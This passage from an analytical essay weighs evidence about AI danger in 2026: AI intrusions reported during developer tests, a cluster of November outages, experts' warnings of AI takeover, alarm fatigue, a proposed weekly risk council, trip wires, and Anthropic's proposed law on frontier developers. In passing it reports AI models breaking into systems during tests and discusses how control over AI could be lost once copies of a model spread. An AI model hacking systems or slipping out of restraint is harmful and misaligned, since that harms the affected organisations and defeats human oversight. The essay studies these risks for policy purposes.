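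The number of companies involved is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have run similar tests with similar weaknesses, and the first disclosures gave the others a reason to search their own records. Later events will be better evidence. If poor isolation was the main cause, intrusions should stop once testers fix it. Intrusions during ordinary use, by models that nobody had told to hack anything, would be much more worrying.

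### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The cluster drew attention to AI, but the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

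Clusters like this can happen by chance. If large outages are independent and average one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4 per cent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17 per cent. People who had read about AI hacking companies that summer were also more likely to notice a cluster and connect it with AI.

The outages were noise as evidence that AI was attacking American systems. The US director of national intelligence did link one of them to AI indirectly, attributing the National Security Agency's outage to urgent repairs of software flaws that AI had found. This is evidence that AI is good at finding flaws, but developers' tests show that more directly.

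### Experts' warnings and alarm fatigue

After METR's assessment, several prominent commentators said they expected dangerous AI sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was probably most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

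Together, these warnings are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of the people giving them were responding partly to the same document. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can make their errors similar. But some of those errors have been underestimates, as in an experiment from 2021 to 2023 where both AI experts and skilled general forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly on standard tests than it did.

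If the predicted dates pass without incident, officials may stop heeding warnings. Research on other hazards suggests that people usually respond less after false alarms but do not stop responding, though nobody has measured the effect for AI. Some loss of belief would be reasonable. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 30 per cent or 1 per cent. After one year without a catastrophe, he should give the higher figure a probability of about 41 per cent, and after three such years about 26 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe in the fourth year would still be almost 9 per cent, which is more than enough to justify keeping cheap precautions in place.

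Experts can limit alarm fatigue by giving a probability and a date with each warning, so that others can score their forecasts. A warning that AI "might" take over soon is as vague as the CIA's "continuing possibility" in 1950. It also helps if experts don't cite every outage as a sign of danger.

### Easterly's weekly council

Easterly compares the incidents of 2026 with the Phoenix memo and the other scattered warnings before 11 September. She wants the US government to convene an AI risks council every week, with technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including foreign ones, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is. Their classified assessment would list the evidence for and against each scenario and go to one White House official, who could order more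 tests or take the matter to the president. She thinks the government could do this without a new agency or law.

The council would address the kind of scattering of evidence that preceded Pearl Harbor and 11 September. It would also make one person responsible for responding, so that a warning could not stall because each official assumed someone else was acting.

The council would do less to correct a shared mistaken belief. On the night before 7 October 2023, the Israeli commanders who conferred about the signs mostly accepted the same innocent explanations. Company leaders would also help judge their own products, and without a legal duty to disclose awkward evidence, they could leave it out. A weekly search for the most dangerous explanation could become as routine as America's permanent yellow terrorism alert, and a single official who disbelieved the assessments could block them, as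 Zeira did. If the council recorded its expectations each week and later checked them against events, it could at least see whether it was raising too many alarms.

### The case against automatic trip wires

A trip wire is an indicator that automatically sets off a response. Sarma and colleagues advise against relying on trip wires for AI. They point out that AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to remain difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute the importance of these thresholds when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

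The history of ignored milestones is weak evidence against trip wires, because governments had not promised to do anything when AI reached those milestones. It could equally be a reason for them to make such promises in advance. An automatic response would stop leaders from waiting for certainty after they receive a warning.

A better objection is that the right indicator is hard to choose. Israel's Concept held that Egypt would not attack without bombers, so their absence reassured analysts until the war began. A government that waits for AI to pass a particular test could likewise miss a danger that the test does not measure. A developer might also interpret its test results in a way that keeps them just below the threshold.

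Sarma and colleagues favour triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials could still reassess and do nothing. A compromise would make small, reversible steps automatic, such as an outside investigation or a short delay, and leave larger ones to officials' judgement.

Governments that wait for a decisive sign may also act too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that they may be unable to recognise the point after which they can no longer restrain AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but a few chips can run the finished model, and nobody can easily prove that every copy is gone. The paper therefore recommends preparing the means of control early, while it is fairly cheap. Preparing does not require agreement that catastrophe is near, but some measures, such as tracking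 chips, need international cooperation that may be hard to obtain without that agreement.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law for the leading AI developers but opposes a general pause. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

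Evaluators with legal access would reduce the companies' control over the evidence, and the wait would give officials time to respond before the next step, though it might be too short. METR worked at Anthropic for 78 days, so a 60-day wait would have ended before its investigation did, and a 90-day wait would have left 12 days for a decision. The plan also would not make leaders receptive, since a government could still decline to use its power to block training. An American law would not bind a rival's secret programme.

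According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern is reasonable in general, since the cost of complying with rules tends to favour rich companies over small ones, as Sarma and colleagues note. But the charge is stronger against rules that also cover small developers than against a compulsory wait for those with the strongest models, because the wait would delay Anthropic itself. Even so, a wait could suit a company unwilling to slow down alone if all its main rivals had to wait too.

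Amodei has a stake in the rules, which is a reason to check his evidence against other sources. Stalin had grounds to distrust British warnings in 1941, but he could have compared them with the German divisions on his border. American officials can ask Hugging Face what happened to its systems, and METR has published an investigation of that incident. Congress could also demand the unredacted assessment of Anthropic, as Mowshowitz recommends, and have people with no stake in the company judge whether it supports METR's conclusion.
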